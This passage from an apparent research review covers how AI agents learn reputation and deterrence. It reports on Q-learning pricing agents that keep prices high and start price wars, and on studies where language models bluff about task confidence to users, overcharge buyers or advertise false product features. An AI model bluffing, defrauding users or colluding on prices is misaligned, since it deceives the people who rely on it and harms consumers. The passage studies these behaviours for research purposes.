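To model its own reputation, an agent must represent what its partner believes about it, which is different from representing the partner's type. But that belief often depends entirely on the agent's past actions. In Dalkıran and Yüksel's example of the firm and its customers, a probe could predict the customers' belief perfectly from a network that only counted rounds of high effort. The probe's success would therefore not show whether the network represented a belief or a count.

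An experimenter can test whether a network represents the audience's beliefs or only the agent's own record by changing what the audience sees while keeping that record the same. For example, one group of customers could see all ten rounds of high effort and another only the last two, with the firm told which group it faces. A network that only counts its own high-effort rounds would represent both cases the same way. If a probe trained on some audiences also predicts the beliefs of new ones, that is better evidence that the network tracks what the audience knows.

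Researchers disagree about how much more an agent would need to have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), describes a "ravine" between scientific and engineering views of the term. For the narrower question of reputation, it is enough to ask whether a representation of the audience's belief influences the agent's actions when those actions reduce its immediate payoff.

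Answering that requires intervening on the network. Once a probe has found a pattern of activity that corresponds to "the next rival thinks I am tough", the experimenter can weaken or strengthen the pattern and watch what the agent does. Suppose the eighth rival has entered in the ten-rival chain-store game. In equilibrium, a fight must raise an ordinary incumbent's reputation to exactly 0.25, so the incumbent fights with probability 1/3 if its reputation is 0.10 and 3/4 if it is 0.20. An agent that uses the pattern as the theory describes should therefore fight more often when the experimenter strengthens it, even though the visible record and the number of remaining rivals stay the same.

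The experimenter would also need to alter unrelated patterns by the same amount, because any large disturbance might change the agent's behaviour. Even a clean result would apply only to the situations tested. The same test could be run on a language model, and the evidence would not depend on the plans the model writes down.

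## Whether the threats that pricing agents learn really deter

A firm that answers a rival's price cut with a price war accepts lower profits for a while to deter further cuts, much as an incumbent does when it fights an entrant. Price wars are easier to study than beliefs inside a network because researchers can run forced-deviation tests on simulated firms.

The simulated markets in these experiments contain no hidden types. Each firm is rewarded for profit, and neither could secretly be a type that prefers to fight. The experiments can therefore test whether agents learn from reward to deter one another, but not whether an agent imitates such a type to gain a reputation. The threat of lost future profit can still deter a rival, as in the infinitely repeated chain-store game.

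### Two Q-learners and a forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two firms, each run by a Q-learner. Each unit costs 1 to make, and each firm chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 every round. A firm that undercuts its rival wins some, but not all, of the rival's customers. The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, about 1.47. When both firms charge it, neither can gain in a single round by changing its own price. Joint profit is highest at the monopoly price, about 1.93, where each firm earns 51% more than at the Nash price.

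Each agent based its choice only on the two prices from the previous round. That gives 225 possible situations and 15 prices to choose from in each, so its table held 3,375 estimates. The discount factor was 0.95. Agents chose prices at random at first, then less and less often. A run ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Over 1,000 runs, average final profits were 85% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

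To find out why neither agent undercut the other, the researchers ran a forced-deviation test. They made one agent cut its price for one round to the most profitable level for that round, then let both agents follow their tables again. The other agent cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds.

When two firms have settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, each earns about 0.32 a round by the model's demand formula. A firm that undercuts to 1.62 earns 0.35. Its rival then drops to about 1.54, and the first firm prices just above that and earns about 0.25. In this first round of the price war, it loses more than twice what it gained by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues found that the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and described the pattern as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

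They had other reasons for this reading. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further, which would be odd if they were just returning to the prices they had settled on. Agents that could not remember past prices, or that cared little about the future, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Across different learning settings, harsher retaliation was correlated with higher profits (0.76).

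But in the example above, retaliating costs the other firm almost nothing at first. If it kept its price at 1.78 while the cheater charged about 1.56, it would earn only 0.20 in that round. By dropping to 1.54 it earns 0.26, within half a percent of the most it could earn. The chain-store incumbent, by contrast, loses money in the round in which it fights. Reputation theory requires that kind of immediate sacrifice, and this retaliation doesn't involve one, even though a price war leaves both firms worse off than continued high prices would.

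### What else sets off the price war

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market. They then switched off learning, so each agent followed a fixed table, and repeated the forced undercut. The other agent cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices. The undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. On this test, the results closely match the earlier ones.

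Next, they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round, which sends customers to the other firm. In 960 pairs, the other agent cut its price anyway, to about 1.51 from an average of 1.78, and prices then recovered as they had after an undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit Epivent and Lambin with discovering that price rises set off the same price wars as undercutting. The result shows that the agents do not specifically target undercutting. It does not rule out punishment, because a rule that punishes every departure from an agreed price would also react to a rise.

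In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led back to the same price or the same cycle of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as their pivotal finding, because such a pair would recover from any disturbance, whatever caused it. Training had some effect, since pairs of random tables returned only 70% of the time and took about 14 rounds instead of 5. Calvano and colleagues saw much the same in 92% of their runs, but took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

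We think this finding is weaker evidence against punishment than it first appears. Two Pavlov players in the prisoner's dilemma also return to cooperation from any starting point, yet they can still make defection unprofitable, because a lone defection leads to a round in which both defect. A forgiving punishment and a mechanical return to old prices can look the same, so the decisive test is whether any deviation is profitable.

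### Agents with unfamiliar partners

If an agent has learned a general threat, the threat should also work on partners it has never met. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched agents from separate training runs, with learning still off. Average prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. Prices were no higher when the re-matched agents came from runs that had settled on the same price.

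Calvano and colleagues had tried re-matching agents with learning switched on. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level, then recovered much of the loss as the agents adjusted to each other. The recovery took less than a tenth of the original training time, but that was still tens of thousands of rounds. An incumbent that meets a series of new rivals would gain little from a threat that each rival needs thousands of rounds to learn.

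Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each agent with a program that charges a high price until its partner undercuts it, and then charges the Nash price forever. A patient agent should not undercut this program, but 77% of the 2,048 agents did so within four rounds. The agents had not learned a general rule that undercutting leads to price wars. Their tables could have held a proper punishment rule, since the researchers wrote two such rules by hand in the same format and both worked as intended.

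### The best way to cheat

In the standard test, the cheater undercuts once and then goes back to the prices in its learned table. A firm that planned to cheat could also choose its later prices. It might, for example, set the most profitable price during the price war and undercut again as soon as its partner raised its price.

The partner's table is fixed, so finding the best such plan is an ordinary decision problem with 225 situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved it exactly for every agent. The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

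This seems at first to conflict with the finding by Calvano and colleagues that, in about half of runs, both agents played best responses at the prices they had settled on. Across all runs, the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation changed one price at a time and assumed that the agent would follow its learned table afterwards. The original description fits this reading because it mentions solving a system of linear equations, and the equations would not be linear if the agent could choose the best price at every later step. An agent that cannot profit from a single change at its usual prices may still profit from several changes in a row.

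Differences in training explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs of agents until they met the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%.

### Is it punishment?

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about Q-learners. They clone a running market and force one firm in the clone to cut its price for one round, while the original market continues without the cut. Both markets use the same random draws, so the cut should account for any later difference between them.

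Even a firm that cares only about current profit will partly follow a rival's price down, so the test needs a benchmark. In this market, such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut. The Q-learners lowered theirs by 1.3, and the rival lost money by making the original cut. Tran and Yu classify this response as punishment.

Both papers find that a one-round undercut loses money and that Q-learners also start price wars after a price rise, but they apply different tests. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it is stronger than the benchmark and a one-round deviation is unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ask whether any deviation is profitable, and only they calculated the most profitable one.

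The strongest evidence for calling the response punishment may be a comparison in Tran and Yu's appendix, where Q-learners with a discount factor of zero showed no clear response to either a price cut or a price rise. The price war therefore seems to depend on agents valuing future profit, as a real threat would. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds some theoretical support by showing that charging high prices regardless of what the rival does is generally not an equilibrium for Q-learning firms, but that high prices can be an equilibrium if any deviation triggers a permanent price war.

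Q-learning can also produce a much simpler rule. The pricing algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to reward mutual cooperation and punish a deviation for exactly one round. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found a price war and recovery in every run it retained for analysis, with less variation than Calvano and colleagues had seen. But the same pattern appeared in about 20% of the simulations in which cheating was profitable. Prices can therefore drop and recover after a deviation even when the drop is too small to deter it.

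High profits are even weaker evidence that threats deter. Tran and Yu had Q-learners trade an asset whose value only they knew. Large orders move the price against everyone who trades on that knowledge, so the traders earn more together if each holds back. Their orders were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet when one trader was made to order more, the other never reacted, and the deviating trader raised its profit. Traders that ignored the future held back even more. The agents held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Random noise sometimes made large orders look bad, and the agents then stopped trying them. The effect disappeared when agents also learned what other orders would have earned.

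We think the pricing agents' retaliation is a real but limited deterrent. It makes cheating unprofitable for a firm that undercuts once and then returns to its routine, but not for a firm that can predict its partner's reactions and plan around them, which is the kind of rival reputation theory assumes. But the 17.5% figure overstates what a competitor could easily gain, because the calculation assumes that the cheater knows its partner's complete table and that the partner never adapts.

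### Language models trained on profit

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. In each round the model read a description of the market and the results of up to eight earlier rounds, then replied with a price. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs eight games at a time and makes a reply more likely if it led to more profit than the group's average. Games lasted 16 rounds, and each price also got credit for later profits, with a discount factor of 0.9.

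The researchers varied the rival that the models trained against, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%. The table shows the first run with each training rival. The last column gives the total gain over nine rounds for the copy that cut its price, as a share of one round's Nash profit.

| Training rival | Usual price between copies | Other copy's response per unit of the cut | Cheater's gain |
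|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself (self-play) | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A program that copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A program that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to set its price at cost plus 0.50, which happens to be close to the Nash price. It ignored its rival and still added 0.50 when the researchers multiplied the cost and all other money values by ten. The forced price cut lost money only because prices were already near the competitive level.

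The copying program posts whatever price the model charged in the previous round. Undercutting it wins customers for one round and then brings its price down too, so the model learned to keep its price high. But the program never cuts first, so the model never had to respond to a cut. Tran and Yu say the model learned to be deterred but not to deter others. Two copies of it keep prices high together, even though either could profit by undercutting the other.

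The cheating program normally charges the monopoly price, but from the third round on it cuts its price by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model learned to match these cuts. Matching raises its profit immediately, whether or not it deters further cuts. Suppose the program cuts to 1.59 and then returns to 1.93. A model that matches the cut one round later is the cheaper firm in that round, and by our calculation it earns about 0.41 instead of the 0.34 it would earn at the monopoly price. If the program cuts again, matching still earns more than keeping the price high.

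When two copies of this model play each other, the same habit can deter cheating. If both charge 2.00, each earns about 0.33 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.80, it earns 0.42 that round. In the next round it returns to 2.00 while its partner copies the 1.80, and the copy that cheated earns 0.24. Its loss in the second round slightly exceeds its gain in the first.

This deterrence is weak and unreliable. Tran and Yu repeated the training with nine random seeds, and in only four did the copies hold high prices and make a 10% cut unprofitable. Two of the four did so narrowly. In three others, prices were high but the cut was profitable, and in the remaining two the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Even in the successful pairs, smaller cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable because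 the copies were already charging more than the monopoly price.

The count also depends on how many rounds after the cut are included. If two copies take turns making the same 10% price cut forever, the cheater gains 0.395 of a round's Nash profit in one round and loses 0.434 in the next. At a discount factor of 0.95, it has a net gain of 0.20 after nine rounds but a net loss of 0.18 over an endless game. Some pairs that failed the nine-round test might therefore pass a longer one.

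Prices and profits could not have revealed which copies would retaliate, because both kinds charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. When Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market, prices again looked identical, but the forced price cuts correctly identified the firm that retaliated.

### Models that write about price wars

Language models can also set prices from instructions, without training in the market. Tran and Yu tested nine such models in the pricing game. Up to 16% of the open-weight models' responses mentioned price wars or retaliation, but none of these models retaliated in the forced-deviation tests. Some kept prices high for reasons that had little to do with their rival. For example, multiplying the currency unit by ten changed most models' prices relative to the benchmarks, though it should make no difference to a firm that responds to profit.

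The exception was GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. It matched a 10% price cut by its rival in full but did not go lower. Some of its written plans included this strategy of matching a cut at once without undercutting. Even so, only two of its eight games settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level.

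In a follow-up test, the researchers rebuilt one of the two cartel-like games with the same prices, history and written plan, but told the model to maximise only its current profit. The model now lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of its rival's cut, about what a firm with that aim should do, whereas the forward-looking version had matched the cut completely. Both versions had a plan to match cuts, so the plan alone did not determine the model's price. The test covered only four forced cuts in one game, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 retaliated for the sake of later profits.

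### The price war that agents rarely tried

The model could stop the cheating program from cheating again for ten rounds by answering a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both that cut and the Nash price. A price of 1.34 was always low enough. Fighting this way cost the model 27% of a round's Nash profit, which makes it the closest thing in these experiments to an incumbent fighting an entrant at a loss. But a model that answered every cut this way would have earned about 5% more over a game than one that matched the cuts.

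The model did not learn to answer a price cut with a price war in any of the nine runs. Tran and Yu calculated that a price war early in a game would have earned about one round's Nash profit more than matching the cut, so the model would have received a strong training signal, despite the delay in the benefit, if it had tried. But in each run it fought a price war in only 5 to 23 of roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, did so no more often.

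The researchers then replaced one in ten of the model's responses with a price war and trained on the result as if the model had chosen it. In all four runs, the model began to start price wars on its own, in 30% to 58% of its responses to price cuts. It did not learn to do this when the training update ignored the forced price wars. Forcing random prices instead, many of them low enough for a price war, worked in two of three runs, but more slowly. The model therefore needed both to experience price wars and to receive credit in training for what followed.

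The lesson did not transfer well. In three of the four runs, copies of the model fought only in situations like those where the researchers had forced the price wars, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or in the first few rounds of a game. At 2.00, the price where the copies settled, they matched a 10% cut just once, and the cut was profitable. In the fourth run, they also fought at 2.00, and every cut the researchers tested lost money.

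Q-learners, which try every price, can find the price war without such help. When Tran and Yu trained 50 of them against the same cheating program, 49 learned to use the price war regularly. They needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With about the same amount as the language models, only one in 50 ever used it. The available prices also mattered. Q-learners restricted to Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices, which do not go low enough to stop this program, learned only to match.

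Limited exploration may also explain why the Q-learners in the original market deter one-round price cuts but not better plans. Under Calvano and colleagues' main settings, an agent still picks a random price about 1.8% of the time after a million rounds, but it picks two in a row only about once in 3,000 rounds. Late in training, deviations therefore mostly last one round before the agent returns to its routine, and these are the deviations that its partner's response makes unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly argue that the agents stop testing alternatives before they can find the profitable ones. When they increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200 without adding training, average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level.

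Exploration is not enough if the agent's training rival never does anything the agent needs to deter. A model that trains with copies of itself never meets a rival that cheats systematically, and one that trains with a program that copies its prices never sees its rival cut prices first. When Tran and Yu used self-play to further train a model that had learned to match price cuts, its retaliation faded sooner and a 10% cut became profitable for its rival. Other work likewise found that agents learn to react to their partners when those partners behave differently from one another.

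Reward alone taught these agents to respond to a rival's prices in ways that sometimes made cheating unprofitable. In the language models, this deterrence was mostly a side effect of matching price cuts for immediate gain. To learn to fight at a loss, an agent also had to try fighting often enough to see the result, and its rival had to back down in response. Both conditions held for the Q-learning incumbent in the chain-store example.

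## Language models in games where their honesty is uncertain to the other player

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, put a language model in a game derived from the 1982 reputation models. The user does not know whether the model is honest, so this game has hidden types, unlike the pricing experiments. The researchers worked out the game's equilibrium and compared the model's behaviour with it.

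### A user, an agent and a confidence report

The user has one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself or delegate it to an AI agent. A completed task is worth 1 to her. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, but the effort lowers her payoff by 0.50. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.10 even when the agent fails. Delegating is therefore better for her than doing the task herself only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

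The agent privately learns whether the task is easy (an 85% chance of success) or hard (a 15% chance of success), then reports high or low confidence. Agents differ in honesty and ability. An honest agent, the commitment type, always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it more fees. Tasks are easy 80% of the time for a high-ability agent and 20% of the time for a low-ability one. The user starts with a probability for each trait and revises both by Bayes' rule after every report. She also learns from the result only if she delegated the task.

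A strategic agent with a hard task has a choice much like the chain-store incumbent's. It can truthfully report low confidence, which gives up today's fee but helps it build a reputation for honesty. Or it can bluff by reporting high confidence, earning the fee but probably failing at the task.

### Why full honesty is not an equilibrium

If the user expects every agent, even a strategic one, to report truthfully, she will take a high report to mean an easy task and put any failure down to bad luck, since easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust. Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is not an equilibrium in either round if the reports affect the agent's payoff. In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it bluffs on every hard task if the user acts on high reports.

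The user may delegate even though she knows this. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it has high ability. If strategic agents always report high confidence, two thirds of high-confidence reports still come from easy tasks. The chance of success after such a report is then about 62%, just enough for her to delegate.

### When a failed bluff costs the agent its reputation

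In that example, one failure lowers the probability that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%. After another high report, the chance of success would be only 45%, so the user would stop delegating. A success would keep her trust. Arghal and colleagues call such starting beliefs fragile. If she starts 90% sure of both traits, the probability of honesty is still 75% after a failure, and she keeps delegating. They call these beliefs robust. They also describe an "exposed" region, where even a success loses the user's trust, but none of the beliefs they tested falls in it.

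A strategic agent with a robust reputation should bluff on every hard task, because it will still earn the next fee if it fails. If its reputation is fragile, the best choice depends on how much the next fee matters to it. In the paper, δ is the weight on the present fee and 1 − δ is the weight on the next one, so a high δ means an impatient agent, whereas a high discount factor usually means a patient one.

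If all strategic agents bluff, a low report proves that an agent is honest and secures the next fee. A bluff earns the current fee, weighted by δ, but has an 85% chance of losing the next fee, weighted by 1 − δ. Bluffing every time is therefore best if δ is greater than 0.85 × (1 − δ), or above about 0.46, which Arghal and colleagues call the myopia threshold.

Below the threshold, a strategic agent with a fragile reputation bluffs on only some hard tasks. It would lose too much by always bluffing, but if it never bluffed, the user would forgive failures and it could then bluff without losing anything. The result is a semi-separating equilibrium, like the one in the late rounds of the chain-store game. The bluffing rate depends on the user's beliefs, not on δ.

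In the 50% example, the equilibrium bluffing rate is about 65%. A low report in this example suggests honesty but also low ability, since low-ability agents get more hard tasks. Bluffing has to be common enough for the evidence of honesty to offset the evidence of low ability. At 65%, a user who has just seen a low report is indifferent between trusting and not trusting a high one in the next round.

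### What the model did

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, so its mistakes may not carry over to newer models. They combined five probabilities of honesty, from 10% to 90%, with the same five probabilities of high ability, and tested each of the 25 belief states with four values of δ. For every combination, they gave the model an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times, which produced 3,999 valid answers.

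The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

| User's initial beliefs | | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (7 states) | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile (9 states) | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Equilibrium, average | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too distrustful to delegate (9 states) | Model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

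At the highest δ, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff on every hard task in all 16 robust and fragile states. The model bluffed on 72% of these tasks. The equilibrium strategy is the same in the robust states at lower values of δ, and including those cases lowers the model's rate to about 65%.

Once δ passed the threshold, bluffing rose by 12 percentage points in the fragile states, as theory predicts, but it also rose by 16 points in the robust states, where theory predicts no change. In the fragile states at low δ, the model's bluffing rate closely matched the equilibrium rate only on average. The equilibrium rates ranged from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's stayed between 52% and 62%.

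A simpler rule could explain the rise in both regions. Only one tested value of δ is above 0.46, and it is also the only one at which the present fee counts for more than the next. A model that bluffed more whenever the present fee counted for more would show the same jump, without considering how a failure affects its reputation. Tests with δ between 0.46 and 0.50 would help to separate the two explanations.

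### Coherent choices from mistaken estimates

Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each option in this round and the next. In 31% of its answers, it valued the two options exactly equally. In the rest, it chose the option with the higher stated value 95% of the time. Its choices therefore usually followed from the values it stated, but many of those values were wrong.

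The model underestimated the user's trust. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. In the robust states, it expected only 44% of the next fee on hard tasks, whichever report it sent, although the user was certain to pay in full. When it admitted low confidence in those states, its estimates implied that bluffing would have lost it 30% of a fee in the next round, but the true loss was zero. In the fragile states, its estimate of the loss was 34%, close to the true 32%. The model seems to have treated its reputation as fragile in every state.

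Arghal and colleagues checked this explanation by putting the model's stated next-round payoffs into the theory's decision rule. The rule predicted a 17-point jump in the robust states, compared with the 16 points they had observed. However, the model wrote its payoffs and its report in the same answer, so a decision it had already reached may have shaped some of the numbers.

The experiment provides evidence on some of the five signs of reputation-building. A truthful low report gives up a fee whenever the user would have accepted a bluff, and the model did this less often when the future counted for less. The experimenters varied the user's doubt about the agent's honesty but never removed it, and they did not hide the agent's record. They calculated the benefit from the user's later response instead of observing it. Some of the truthful reports may have come from a habit of honesty. At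 the highest δ, truth-telling on hard tasks was never the equilibrium choice for a trusted agent, yet the model told the truth on 28% of them.

### The prompt supplied the user's beliefs

The prompt included the user's exact probabilities that the model was honest and able, and stated that the user applied Bayes' rule and would carry her updated beliefs into the next round. It also described the model as a strategic, high-ability agent and stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The study therefore tests whether a model can use the user's beliefs when it is given them, but not whether it would work them out or think of protecting its reputation without being prompted.

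The model's use of the beliefs also depended on the prompt's wording. Arghal and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt. In the most basic version, the model often assumed that dishonest agents report the opposite of the truth, and they discarded the bluffing rates from that version. In the other five, the rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%.

When the prompt asked only for a report, raising the user's initial belief in the agent's honesty from 10% to 90% changed the bluffing rate by 1 percentage point. When a second prompt gave the same information but also asked how likely the user was to delegate after each report, the same increase in initial belief raised the bluffing rate by 41 percentage points. A third prompt told the model to work out the effects on both rounds but did not make it state an estimate, and the user's initial belief again made almost no difference.

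Every version of the prompt included the user's beliefs, but the model responded to them only when it had to give numerical estimates of what the user would do or what it would earn. This is some evidence that a written estimate of another player's response can influence a model's choice, and it is also a reason not to read too much into one prompt. The jump was not larger in the fragile states than in the robust ones in any of the five versions, so the model's failure to distinguish them is a more stable result than its overall rate of bluffing.

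### Real questions

The main experiment gave the model the exact chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest misjudgement. Arghal and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chances. They asked each question both outside the game and as the game's first round, with no user reply or second round. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

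| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, but almost two thirds of the increase came from less accurate answers. The experiments did not establish why the game made the model less accurate. Shortening the prompt, allowing longer answers and removing the instruction to reason about the user did not eliminate the drop in accuracy.

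The model's reported confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is better evidence of bluffing. The figures imply that average confidence stayed at about 90% when the model was right but rose from about 62% to 77% when it was wrong. A user could no longer rely on low confidence to identify likely mistakes. In the game, the model reported exactly 100% confidence for 56% of its answers.

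### The loss to users

Arghal and colleagues used the bluffing rates from the main experiment to calculate how much users would lose. A user gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. One accepted bluff therefore cancels the gain from almost two good delegations.

A user who believes every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs, because a high report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones. She could avoid the rest by delegating less.

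When every agent is strategic, the naive user's loss depends heavily on the agents' ability. She loses 36% of the potential gain if they all have high ability and 562% if they all have low ability, in which case she would be far better off with no agent. She breaks even when 64% of strategic agents have high ability.

The researchers did not test the model in the second round, so these figures depend on their assumption that strategic agents would bluff on every hard task in that round, as the equilibrium predicts. About two thirds of the naive user's loss comes from that round. Since the model bluffed less in the first round than theory predicted, the true loss could be smaller.

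### Sellers who know more than their buyers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a different opportunity for dishonesty, like the one a car mechanic has. Four buyers each have a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the four sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who can also stay out of the market and receive 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment, but they can supply the cheap one and charge for the expensive one.

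Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-round markets for each set of conditions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every buyer and seller. Without rules against cheating, sellers with no stated objective always planned to supply the cheap treatment at the high price, which averaged 8. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff did the same. A buyer who expected this would also expect to lose 3 on average by entering the market, and none entered.

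The researchers then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds under each set of conditions. In some, each seller kept the same label throughout, so a buyer could recognise one who had cheated her, while in others the labels changed between rounds. Prices fell and most buyers entered, but cheating remained common. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment to buyers with big problems, alongside results from an earlier experiment with people.

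| Sellers | Buyers could not recognise sellers | Buyers could recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |

A single sentence about fairness changed the sellers' honesty far more than the chance to build a reputation did. Recognition raised the market's total income by 38% when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered it by 36% when they were told to maximise their own payoff.

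This comes close to the test of hiding an agent's record from its audience, since the conditions differed only in whether buyers could link a seller to its past. But the small response is weak evidence against reputation-building. Standard theory predicts no effect here, because everyone knew when the game would end and the experiment included no honest type for sellers to imitate.

The buyers also gave sellers little reason to be honest. They mostly chose by price and kept returning to sellers who cheated them. At the average prices, a buyer who expected to be cheated would have earned at most about 1 per round, less than by staying out. The missing sign of reputation-building here is a benefit from how others respond. Among recognisable sellers with no stated objective, plans to undertreat rose by about 5 percentage points over the 16 rounds. These sellers may have given reputation less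 weight as the end approached, or they may have responded to the lack of punishment from buyers.

Public ratings may not help if buyers use them poorly. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market in *Agent Bazaar*. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings, while the ratings of sellers programmed to cheat fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1, but language-model buyers did not consistently use the difference.

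### Ratings that could not affect sales

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had ten GPT-4o sellers trade with ten GPT-4o buyers for ten rounds. A seller earned 4 on a high-quality product and 6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating. A seller could have earned 54 a round by always cheating, compared with 16 by selling only high-quality goods.

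Only about 13% of sales were fraudulent, although theory predicts that every seller will cheat from the first round, since ratings changed neither sales nor prices. Sellers earned an average of about 12 per round. Their prompt included the statement that a higher rating might attract more buyers. They may have been protecting a reputation that brought them no benefit, much as gpt-oss-120b protected one that was already safe, or they may have been honest by default.

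In every round, Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers to imagine that it was the last, and all of them chose to sell low-quality goods. But the question presented that choice as the way to maximise profit, so it tested whether the model could recognise an incentive that had been pointed out to it. The sellers' written reasoning turned more towards deception in rounds 8 to 10, although their output gives less support for a late decline in honesty. They made about 48 low-quality products in the first round and between 10 and 13 in each round after that.

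In another version of the market, sellers could stake 8 on a claim of high quality and lose it if a buyer proved the claim false. The number of fraudulent sales fell from about 46 to 14. A seller caught lying loses the stake immediately, so the stake can deter fraud even in the last round, when a reputation has no further use.

### Making a reputation penalty count

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing a good rating would make language-model merchants more honest. The merchants wrote product listings and competed for customers, who preferred listings with more features. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features the merchants added were false, although the prompt told them to be honest.

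The platform in this experiment cannot check the products. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and uses them to update each merchant's reputation score r, which runs from 0 to 1. A lower score means fewer sales. The score falls by c × (1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075), where D is the complaint rate and c sets the strength of the penalty, and it recovers slowly over time. The platform ignores complaint rates below 7.5% to protect honest merchants from mistaken complaints. It penalises highly rated merchants more because buyers check those merchants' claims less.

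Yang and colleagues ran this test on four models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The penalty alone barely changed how much they lied. The researchers then added a short note after any round in which a merchant's score fell. The note reminded the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty or false claims. When the note stayed in the prompt from then on, the rate of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A neutral note that appeared at the same times had no such effect.

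If the note disappeared once the score recovered, the merchants started lying again. Their score fell, the note returned, and they became more honest for a while. They were evidently reacting to a recent loss and had no lasting plan to keep a good reputation.

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-interest, because the merchants lied freely when their score could not fall. But when the researchers showed the note in every round, merchants became honest even when they had nothing to lose by lying. The note's wording can therefore make merchants honest without a penalty. A fairer test would show some merchants the same note at the same times while protecting their sales.

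The merchants' explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. In one version, each round's prompt included a warning that false claims would hurt reputation and then sales. Depending on the model, the merchants described correcting their own mistakes in between 27% and 69% of their explanations, but about half of the features they added were still false.

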